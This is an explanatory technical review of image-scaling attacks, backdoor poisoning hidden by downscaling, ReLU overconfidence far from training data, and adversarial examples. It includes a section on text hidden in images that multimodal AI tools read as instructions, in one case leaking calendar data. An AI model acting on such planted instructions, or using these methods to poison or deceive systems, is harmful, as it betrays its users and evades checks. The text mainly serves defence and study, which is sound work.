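A resizer with a narrow kernel skips most of the pixels in a large picture, so an attacker needs to change only the pixels it uses. The picture then looks normal at full size but shows something else after downscaling. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, altered a photograph of a sloth measuring 3,744 by 6,660 pixels. TensorFlow's default resizer turned it into an image of a shark at InceptionV3's input size of 299 by 299 pixels. Another version also contained a boat, which appeared only at 224 by 224.

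The default resizer was bilinear and calculated each new pixel from four original ones. Hiding the shark in the photograph therefore required changing at most 357,604 of its 24.9 million pixels, or 1.4%.

### Why a few pixels are enough

Suppose a resizer shrinks a row of nine pixels to three by copying the second, fifth and eighth. All nine have a brightness of 200, and an attacker wants the three in the small row to be 40, 120 and 60.

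| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Altered | 200 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 120 | 200 | 200 | 60 | 200 |

The attacker gets exactly the row they wanted and leaves six pixels unchanged. In a whole picture, this resizer reads a third of the rows and a third of the columns, so only one pixel in nine has to change. If the attacker starts from a picture three times as wide and three times as high, the share falls to one in 81.

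Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, stated the general problem as a search for the smallest alteration that works:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the large source image, $T$ is the small target image and $\Delta$ is the alteration. The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The constraint keeps every pixel of the downscaled result within $\varepsilon$ of the target, and Xiao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1% of the brightness range. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 255.

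Standard optimisation software can easily find the best $\Delta$ because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights that don't depend on the picture. The attack still works badly for some pairs of pictures. For example, hiding a black target in a white source leaves dark dots that a person may notice.

### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker needs to know only the resizing algorithm and the output size, which are easy to guess because only a few algorithms and input sizes are common. Xiao and colleagues searched 600 settings (100 sizes for each of six combinations of library and algorithm) with 150 test images, since each image could test four settings at once.

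An attacker sometimes doesn't need to know which scaling algorithm is used. In the nine-pixel row, each new pixel falls exactly on an old one, so fixed-width bilinear and bicubic kernels give the old pixel all the weight and behave like nearest-neighbour resizing. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, this happens in OpenCV and TensorFlow whenever the scaling ratio is an odd whole number, which an attacker can arrange by choosing the size of the source image.

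An ordinary adversarial example makes the network misclassify a picture that still looks right to a person at the network's input size. In a scaling attack, the resized picture that the network receives really does show a different class, such as a shark. Making the network more robust doesn't help, because "shark" is the correct answer for that picture.

In Lohn's test on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures, InceptionV3 gave the hidden picture's label 86.6% of the time, almost the same as its 86.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures. It gave the visible picture's label 0.2% of the time.

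To make a classifier output the hidden image's label, the attack must be built for the classifier's input size. VGG16 takes 224-pixel inputs, and when the attack was built for 299 pixels, the hidden label was never its top prediction. But its accuracy on the visible images still fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because stray pixels from the hidden images got into the scaled result. An attacker who only wants to cause errors, no matter which, can therefore succeed even with the wrong size.

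### Tests on commercial services and libraries

Xiao and colleagues tried the attack on image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, without being told how any of them resized pictures. They hid the same picture of a sheep in each of 935 pictures from 17 categories, none of which were sheep or similar animals. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every picture "sheep" or "goat" with the highest confidence. Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. When the researchers reported the problem, the three Chinese companies confirmed it and began work on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions. These results describe the services as they were in 2019.

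Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, using 600 pairs of ImageNet pictures with scaling ratios ($\beta$ in the table) from 2 to 10. They also asked 36 people what they saw in some of the altered pictures.

| Resizer | Kernel width in pixels | Network gives the hidden class | Hidden from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | Yes | Yes, at large ratios |
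| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | Yes | Yes, at large ratios |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | Yes | Yes, at large ratios |
| Bilinear, Pillow | $2\beta$ | In 87% of cases | No |
| Bicubic, Pillow | $4\beta$ | Yes | No |

People missed most of the hidden pictures with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5, but always noticed them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizers.

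An attacker can still control the small picture when Pillow uses wide kernels, but only by changing so many pixels that the hidden picture is visible at full size. The attack then has no advantage over uploading the target itself. The attack matters where a person or another program judges the picture at a different size from the network. Content moderation is an obvious case, since the moderating network and the website's users can receive different pictures.

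### Poisoned images that look clean

People who check a training set usually look at the full-size pictures, which makes scaling attacks useful for hiding poisoned images. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, with a network that shrank them back to 32 by 32. The backdoor trigger was a black square in the corner. With the square in 5% of the training images, the backdoor worked almost every time, whether or not a scaling attack hid the square. Close inspection could still reveal odd noise in that corner.

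The second experiment left the labels correct. To make the network call one particular dog a cat, the attacker blends a copy of the dog at 30% opacity into many training pictures of cats. The dog is normally visible, but with the scaling attack it appeared only after resizing, and the full-size pictures had only imperceptible noise added. The poisoning worked nearly as well as it did without the scaling attack.

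Reviewers can counter both tricks by resizing the pictures with the same code used in training and checking the results. A black square would then be visible, though a faint dog in a 32-pixel picture of a cat might still be hard to spot.

### Hidden text in multimodal systems

Interest in the attack revived with multimodal systems, which take both images and text. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* showed that downscaling could make text hidden in a large image readable, and that several commercial products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool and Google Assistant, then treated the text as instructions. In one demonstration, a tool configured to act without user confirmation sent private calendar data to an outside address.

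Later studies measured how often such attacks work. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% for an attack that adjusts the picture according to the target's responses, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, report an average success rate of 58.75% on 300 cases with four closed-source models. But when they tested web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, the hidden text changed the agents' behaviour in only about 4% of cases, so models evidently don't always follow instructions they can read.

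### Resizers that read every pixel

The most direct defence is a resizer that gives every pixel some weight. Area scaling does this most evenly, by averaging all the pixels in each block. In the nine-pixel row, the first three pixels would have to average 40 for the attack to work. Setting the second pixel to 0 and leaving its neighbours at 200 brings the average down only to 133. The smallest change that works lowers all three to 40, which makes the target visible in the full-size row.

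Quiring and colleagues tested this defence against attackers who knew about it. One attack spread its changes over each block, and another changed as few pixels as possible, which was typically about half of them. Both always produced the target class, but always left the target visible at full size. The target was visible even when the attacker searched for source pictures that already resembled it.

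They also adapted the attack to Pillow by allowing large changes to only a few pixels. The adapted attack failed on every bilinear test and succeeded on one of 120 bicubic tests, but the target was obvious in that one.

Averaging has drawbacks. Traces of a failed attack remain in the small picture and can still cause errors. In Lohn's experiment, antialiasing cut the hidden label's share to 0.3% and restored InceptionV3's accuracy on the visible pictures to 82.1%, compared with 85.0% on unaltered pictures, also with antialiasing. Antialiasing also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two points. Lohn attributes this drop to blurring, but some of it may come from using a different resizer than in training. If so, retraining with antialiasing would recover part of the loss. Antialiasing can also make resizing large pictures much slower.

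Whether a product has this protection depends on its library and settings. In 2020, according to Lohn, TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default, while scikit-image had antialiasing on. OpenCV's bicubic kernel still had a fixed width in 2026, as the previous section described. Defaults change between versions, so it is safer to test the resizer in the product itself. Lohn tested resizers by repeatedly shrinking a black 100-by-100 image to 5 by 5, lighting a different pixel each time. Without antialiasing, only four of the 10,000 positions affected a given output pixel.

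### Restoring the pixels that the resizer reads

A developer who has to keep a vulnerable resizer can repair the picture before resizing it. The software works out which pixels the resizer will read and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the resizer also reads. In the nine-pixel row, the remaining neighbours are all 200, so the repair restores the original row.

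Quiring and colleagues found that this median filter stopped every standard attack and recovered the source picture's original prediction in at least 99.6% of cases. It changed the prediction for at most about 1% of unaltered pictures. A faster version, which copies a randomly chosen neighbour instead of taking the median, recovered the original prediction in 88% to 98% of cases.

To defeat a median filter, an attacker has to control about half of the pixels around each pixel the resizer reads. In the tests, informed attackers got images classified as the target class despite the filter only when they could change around 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear marks.

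These defences are all designed to stop an attacker from swapping in a different picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) combined the weakness in the resizer with weaknesses in the network, using a query attack that needs only the predicted label. They found that most existing scaling defences are ineffective when the attacker can also exploit the network behind them, and they demonstrated the problem on a commercial service. A resizer that averages every pixel can stop an attacker from replacing a sloth with a shark but still pass on an ordinary adversarial example, such as a slightly altered sloth that the network misclassifies.

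Averaging may also fail if a picture's broad shapes form a message that fine detail hides at full size, because even correct shrinking removes the detail and keeps the message.

### Detecting an attack

Someone who wants to check a public image collection for manipulated pictures, or find out who uploaded one, needs a detector, because prevention doesn't reveal that an attack took place.

One approach to detecting an attack shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. If the picture was attacked, the two show different things. Another approach checks the picture's frequency spectrum for peaks at predictable places, which appear because the altered pixels lie on an even grid. A third applies the median repair and measures how much the picture changes.

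*Decamouflage* (2020) combined three kinds of detector and reported accurate results. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* retested several of its methods along with new ones, using equal numbers of altered and ordinary pictures. These are some of the average accuracies, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Detection method | Whole picture replaced | Small backdoor square added |
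|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from their expected places | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength of the spectrum at the expected places | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Median repair, whole-picture comparison | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Median repair, comparison by patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare brightness counts | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| *Decamouflage*'s count of peaks anywhere | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Counting peaks anywhere fails because ordinary features, such as a car's radiator grille, also produce them. Most of the other methods fail when an attack changes only a small square, because nearly all of the picture stays the same.

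The perfect score was measured on fewer than 300 ordinary test pictures. A detector that raises no false alarms on that many pictures could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a collection of a million.

The ranking of the methods changes when attackers are informed. An attacker who added a few peaks to the spectrum cut the accuracy of the best method from 100% to about 50%, and 97.7% of the attacks still produced the intended class. The altered pictures lost some brightness and contrast. Comparing brightness histograms is also a weak defense, because an attacker can match the histograms of two pictures that look quite different.

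The median repair should resist attacks better, since an attacker has to alter the surrounding pixels visibly to fool it. This is an inference from earlier tests of the filter, and the patch version may have its own weaknesses, for example if an attacker spreads a trigger over several patches. The paper recommends using spectrum and pixel methods together, alongside prevention.

### Size limits and previews

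An attacker needs a large scaling ratio, so a service can refuse large pictures. Xiao and colleagues suggest accepting only pictures that already have the network's input size. This suits a factory camera but not a website where people upload photographs from their phones.

A looser limit on upload size helps if the resizing kernel is wide enough to cover every pixel at the largest allowed scaling ratio. If the network takes 224-by-224-pixel inputs and uploads are at most 448 by 448 pixels, the ratio never exceeds 2, and a bilinear kernel two pixels wide leaves no gaps. Nearest-neighbour resizing would still skip three quarters of the pixels at that ratio. The limit also has to apply to the original upload. If the service first shrinks a large picture to 448 pixels with a resizer that skips pixels, the attacker can target that step instead.

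Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions and avoiding downscaling. If a system does transform a picture, the firm advises showing the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools. A preview exposes a hidden shark or hidden text only if someone looks at it, so it doesn't protect a service that processes thousands of pictures an hour unattended. It also doesn't help when the person looking at the preview is the attacker. For systems that can act on what they read, Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be a design that requires the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action.

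## How the model family decides predictions far from the training data

The training loss measures error only on the training images, so it hardly constrains a classifier's predictions on images unlike them. Those predictions depend mostly on the model family. As an input moves away from the training data, some families become more confident, others keep the prediction they made at the edge of the data, and a few return to equal probabilities for all classes.

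### Five model families on one problem

Suppose a program reduces each photographed object to two numbers: its colour $x_1$, from green (negative) to yellow (positive), and its size $x_2$ compared with the average. The training set has two limes, at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and two lemons, at (2, 1) and (2, −1). The program is later shown a toy at (10, 0), far yellower than any lemon, and a melon at (0, 10), halfway between green and yellow but far larger than any of the training fruit.

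| Model | Training lemon | Toy at (10, 0) | Melon at (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73% lemon | 99.3% lemon | 50% each |
| ReLU network | 73% lemon | 99.3% lemon | 88% lemon |
| Two nearest neighbours | 100% lemon | 100% lemon | 50% each |
| Decision tree | 100% lemon | 100% lemon | 100% lime |
| RBF model, narrow (γ = 1) | 73% lemon | 50% each | 50% each |
| RBF model, wide (γ = 0.01) | 73% lemon | 88% lemon | 50% each |

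A linear model computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. Here the lemon logit exceeds the lime logit by $0.5x_1$. With two classes, a gap of $D$ between the logits gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-D})$. The toy's gap of 5 therefore gives 99.3%, well above the confidence for a real lemon. The melon gets 50% only because it lies exactly on the boundary between the classes.

A ReLU network consists of layers of units that compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Suppose training produced the gap

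$$D = 0.5\max(0, x_1) - 0.5\max(0, -x_1) + 0.25\max(0, x_2 - 2)$$

The first two terms add up to the linear model. The third term is zero for all four training fruits, so changing its weights slightly would not change the loss. Training leaves those weights near their random starting values, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. For the melon, the third term equals 2, and the network classifies the melon as a lemon with 88% confidence.

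The nearest-neighbour model reports the vote of the two closest training fruits. Both lemons are 8.1 units from the toy and both limes are 12.0 units away, so the vote is unanimously for lemon. The distance of 8.1 would show that the toy is unusual, but it isn't part of the vote.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features and predicts the mix of classes among the training examples that had the same results. This tree needs only one test, whether $x_1$ is above 0. Its prediction stays the same however far the input moves past that threshold.

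A model whose predictions stay constant far from the training data can still predict badly there. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained several models on proteins with a small surface area to predict a measure of their structure. XGBoost, which adds up many trees, explained 61% of the variation among similar proteins but only 27% among larger ones. A standard ReLU network did about as badly, with 58% and 31%. The models predicted a number rather than a class, so these results are only indirect evidence about tree classifiers.

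### Why ReLU networks become certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that almost every ReLU classifier behaves like the first two rows of the table.

The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network computes an affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, which is one matrix multiplication and one addition. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. The fruit network has four regions, separated by the lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$.

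Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ traces a ray of points $\alpha x$ from the origin. There are only finitely many regions, and because each is convex, the ray cannot return to one it has left. Beyond some distance, it therefore stays in one region.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + (a_k - a_l)$$

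where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The second term is constant, while the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ eventually wins, and its lead over every other class increases without limit. Its softmax confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x))}}$$

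and each exponential shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1. With two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 62% at distance 1, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

The theorem requires a network that is piecewise affine up to the softmax, which allows convolutions, skip connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU. It also requires that no region give two classes identical rows in $V$, because the gap between those classes would then stop growing. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction. An exception is the direction of a very small fruit at (0, −10), which stays on the fruit network's boundary at any distance. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit, and the theorem doesn't specify how far they have to go.

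Rescaling the logits after training doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. Developers often use temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, to make confidence more accurate on familiar images, but dividing by 5 would only move the 99.3% point from distance 10 to distance 50. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, doesn't prevent high confidence either. It keeps values in a moderate range during training, but the finished network applies fixed constants, so the normalisation is just another affine step.

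Growing confidence is sometimes justified, since a fruit slightly yellower than every training lemon is probably a lemon. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a related result by Xu and colleagues, that trained ReLU networks approach linear functions along any direction from the origin. They can therefore extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data are varied enough. The paper also warns that people often overstate the scope of such results, which concern ReLU. But other activation functions may have the same problem. According to Ziomek and colleagues, GELU and Swish, two smoother alternatives, behave much like ReLU for large inputs.

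### Kernel width and what counts as unfamiliar

A radial-basis function (RBF) model adds up contributions from the training images. A training image at distance $d$ from the input contributes its weight times $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, so its contribution shrinks with distance. The hyperparameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly it shrinks. At distance 3, the factor is 0.00012 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.91 for $\gamma = 0.01$.

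Far from all training images, every contribution vanishes, the logits become equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training image satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $A$ measures how much the weights of two classes differ in total. In the fruit example, confidence is certain to be within one percentage point of 50% at a distance of 2.3 units for $\gamma = 1$, but only at 25.6 units for $\gamma = 0.01$. The toy is 8.1 units from the nearest lemon. The narrow model therefore gives it 50%, while the wide one gives it 88%, more than a training lemon.

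A narrow kernel also rejects inputs it should accept. An ordinary lemon at (4, 0), only slightly yellower than those in training, gets 50.3% from the narrow model and 86% from the wide one.

The right width also depends on how many numbers describe an input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture moves it about 39 units. With $\gamma = 1$, an RBF model that compared raw pixels would compute a similarity of almost zero between the original and the brighter copy.

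### Do bounded pixel values prevent the problem?

Pixel values stop at 255, so an image can't move infinitely far along a ray. Hein and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Confidence can't reach the 100% limit, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a classifier can be very confident within the permitted range.

They tested this with random noise images, using networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They multiplied each noise image by a growing constant until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median constant was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Then they clipped all values above 1 to 1, which made the results valid images again. The networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them.

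With a constant of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, so these pictures are mostly white with some coloured specks. They lie inside the pixel range, but the networks still classify them with near-total confidence.

Software faults, such as the missing division by 255 described earlier, can also push inputs outside the normal range and into the situation the theorem describes. Other inputs, such as time, have no natural bound. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) studies networks that predict disease scores from a brain scan and a point in time. In its experiments, predictions already matched their theoretical limit a few years beyond the observed times.

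Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images is less extreme. The second column of this table gives the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, and the other two columns cover remedies discussed below.

| Images shown to the network | Standard training | Training on noise (CEDA) | Training on worst-case noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
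| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classroom photographs | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The standard network was 82.5% confident on blurred noise, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It was less confident on photographs of classrooms and more confident on familiar images. A confidence threshold could therefore filter out some of the blurred noise, but not the noise in the last row, where Hein and colleagues had changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 to raise confidence as much as possible.

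Average confidence on blurred noise was 46.3% for the MNIST network and 72.0% for the SVHN network. On altered noise, it was 100.0% for all four standard networks.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues' first remedy, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), mixes noise images into the training data and penalises confident answers on them. In their experiments, half of every batch was noise. The second, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), also searches around each noise image for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, and penalises that one. It minimises

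$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

where $Z$ is a noise image, $p_k(u)$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ for the image $u$, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value. With $\epsilon = 0$ this becomes CEDA.

Both methods left the CIFAR-10 error rate about the same or slightly lower. CEDA lowered confidence on ordinary noise but mostly failed when someone searched nearby for noise that the classifier would label with high confidence. ACET kept confidence low even under that search. Neither method changed confidence much on CIFAR-100 images or classroom photographs, perhaps because these resemble the training images more than they resemble noise.

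ACET provides no guarantee far from the training data, because a network trained with it is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. For CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median scaling factor at which noise reached 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but for CIFAR-100 the median was 9.9 with or without ACET. After clipping, the SVHN network trained with ACET was still overconfident on 50.2% of the images, about half the rate for standard training. The other three ACET networks had rates of 3.4% or less.

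### An extra class that wins far away

Developers can also add a class for "none of these" and train it on a collection of miscellaneous images. But an ordinary extra class has a logit that grows linearly like the others, so another class may still outgrow it. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by squaring the features for the extra class only. Their method, PreLoad, computes its logit as

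$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, G_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

where $G_j(x)$ are the features that feed the last layer. If the features grow in proportion to distance, this logit grows with the square of distance and eventually overtakes the rest.

They proved that with this extra class, the confidence in an original class can never approach 1, regardless of which network produces the features. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class has the highest confidence in the limit for almost every input. Neither result gives the distance at which these effects appear. Suppose the leading class has a logit of $0.5t$ at distance $t$, the other class has 0, and the extra class has $0.01t^2 - 3$. At distance 10, the network is still 99.2% confident in the leading class, and the extra class overtakes it only at about 55.

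Rashid and colleagues multiplied noise images by 10,000 and set each method's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. Networks with standard training accepted at least 99.4% of the scaled noise, and PreLoad accepted none. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to spread its predictions evenly across classes on miscellaneous images, accepted all of it for CIFAR-10. A network with an ordinary extra class accepted 20% on average over five runs, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, as would happen if it accepted all the noise in one run and none in the other four.

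In the same test on realistic images, however, PreLoad did only about as well as an ordinary extra class. Averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 network with standard training accepted 51.1%, the one with an ordinary extra class 5.7% and PreLoad 6.0%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training an extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous pictures, not from squaring the features. A density model fitted to the features of a trained network rejected all the scaled noise but accepted 38.0% of the realistic images, so a model's ability to reject inputs far from the training data is a poor guide to how well it rejects closer ones.

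### Approximate Bayesian last layers

A standard neural network has a single value for each weight, even if many other values would fit the training data almost as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) that doing this for the last layer alone limits confidence far from the training data. They used a Laplace approximation, which centers a bell curve on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

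With two classes, the average prediction is approximately the confidence for an adjusted gap

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

where $\phi$ are the features, $\mu$ is the mean of the last-layer weights and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how uncertain they are. Far away, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow in proportion to distance, so $z$ approaches a constant instead of infinity.

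How much this helps depends on the uncertainty. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, confidence is 82% at distance 10 and never exceeds 83%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 99.97%, which satisfies the theorem but is too high to be of much practical use. Developers can widen the distribution by changing a hyperparameter, but that also lowers confidence on familiar images.

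Kristiadi and colleagues proved the limit on confidence only for two classes. With more classes, they tested noise images multiplied by 2,000. Average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for MNIST. A version of the method that covers all layers, which needs more computation, lowered confidence on MNIST to 55.6%.

For realistic pictures, the Bayesian last layer mostly lowered confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on house numbers and from 97.1% to 92.8% on its own test images. AUROC, the chance that a random house number gets a lower confidence than a random test image, rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

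Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, extended the first method so that confidence far from the training data tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$, given the approximations in the proof. In the first method, the variance of the output grows with the square of distance, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the average gap. The extension adds a random term whose variance grows with the cube of distance, which makes the adjusted gap $z$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$. Developers can add the term to a trained Bayesian network without retraining it.

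Results on ordinary unfamiliar images were mixed. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the extension cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Tuning it on noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2%, but made its confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate.

### Transformers and layer normalisation

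Unlike the networks in Hein's theorem, vision transformers use layer normalisation. This step takes the values the network has computed for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the difference in scale disappears. Rashid and colleagues point out that the outputs of later layers, including the logits, therefore stay bounded. Skip connections can carry large values around a normalisation step, but many transformers normalise again just before the last layer.

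A model with bounded logits can still be highly confident. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives 99.3% confidence. Discarding scale can also make strange inputs look ordinary. A network that kept only the direction of the fruit features would treat the toy at (10, 0) exactly like a lemon at (2, 0).

Ziomek and colleagues proved that a trained fully connected network with at least one layer normalisation has bounded average outputs, whatever the training set. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the outputs grow without limit. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy loss. The bound also grows with the number of training examples, so it may be too loose to matter for a large training set.

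Experiments with ordinary small networks supported the prediction. On simple curves, standard networks continued the trend from the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. In the protein test, layer normalisation raised the share of variation explained among larger proteins from 31% to 50%. It also improved estimates of people's ages from photographs when the training set left out their ethnic group. Ziomek and colleagues don't claim that levelling off is always right, since some trends do continue.

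Developers also combine transformers with Bayesian methods. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) surveys this work and explains that exact Bayesian calculations are usually infeasible for such large models, so researchers approximate them or combine several networks. Some make only selected layers Bayesian to save computation. *A Novel Active Learning Approach to Label One Million Unknown Malware Variants* (2025) replaces the last part of a vision transformer with a Bayesian layer and tries three widths for its bell curve, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The width matters for the same reason as in the two-class formula above, where it determined whether the ceiling was 83% or 99.97%.

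A different approach uses the growth of ReLU features as a warning sign. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to changes, estimates the density of the training data around an input's features. It relies on a theorem that this density tends to zero as inputs move outward along almost every ray, if the features come from a ReLU network that meets certain conditions. The proof depends on the features continuing to grow with distance, so the guarantee would no longer hold if layer normalisation just before the density estimate stopped that growth.

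## Small perturbations that change the predicted class

A classifier can also fail on an image that is almost identical to one it gets right. An attacker can usually turn a correct prediction into a confident wrong one by changing each pixel value by a few levels out of 255, which is too small a change for a person to see.

To study such adversarial examples, researchers usually limit the size of the alteration $\delta$ to some $\epsilon$:

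$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 8 levels. The limit has to be small enough for the true label to stay the same, since an attacker with no limit could replace the image with one of a different class.

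### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is linearity. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, so a perturbation adds $w \cdot \delta$. The attacker gets the largest increase by moving each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

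where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. With 150,528 input values, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score moves by 4.7. If the score is the gap between the logits for cat and dog, that is enough to turn 91% confidence in "cat" into 91% confidence in "dog". Each value contributes only about 0.00003.

Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less. If all the weights have the same magnitude and each input value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise and still fail on a fainter pattern that lines up with its weights.

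For a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear model that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise to the network's training images hardly helped.

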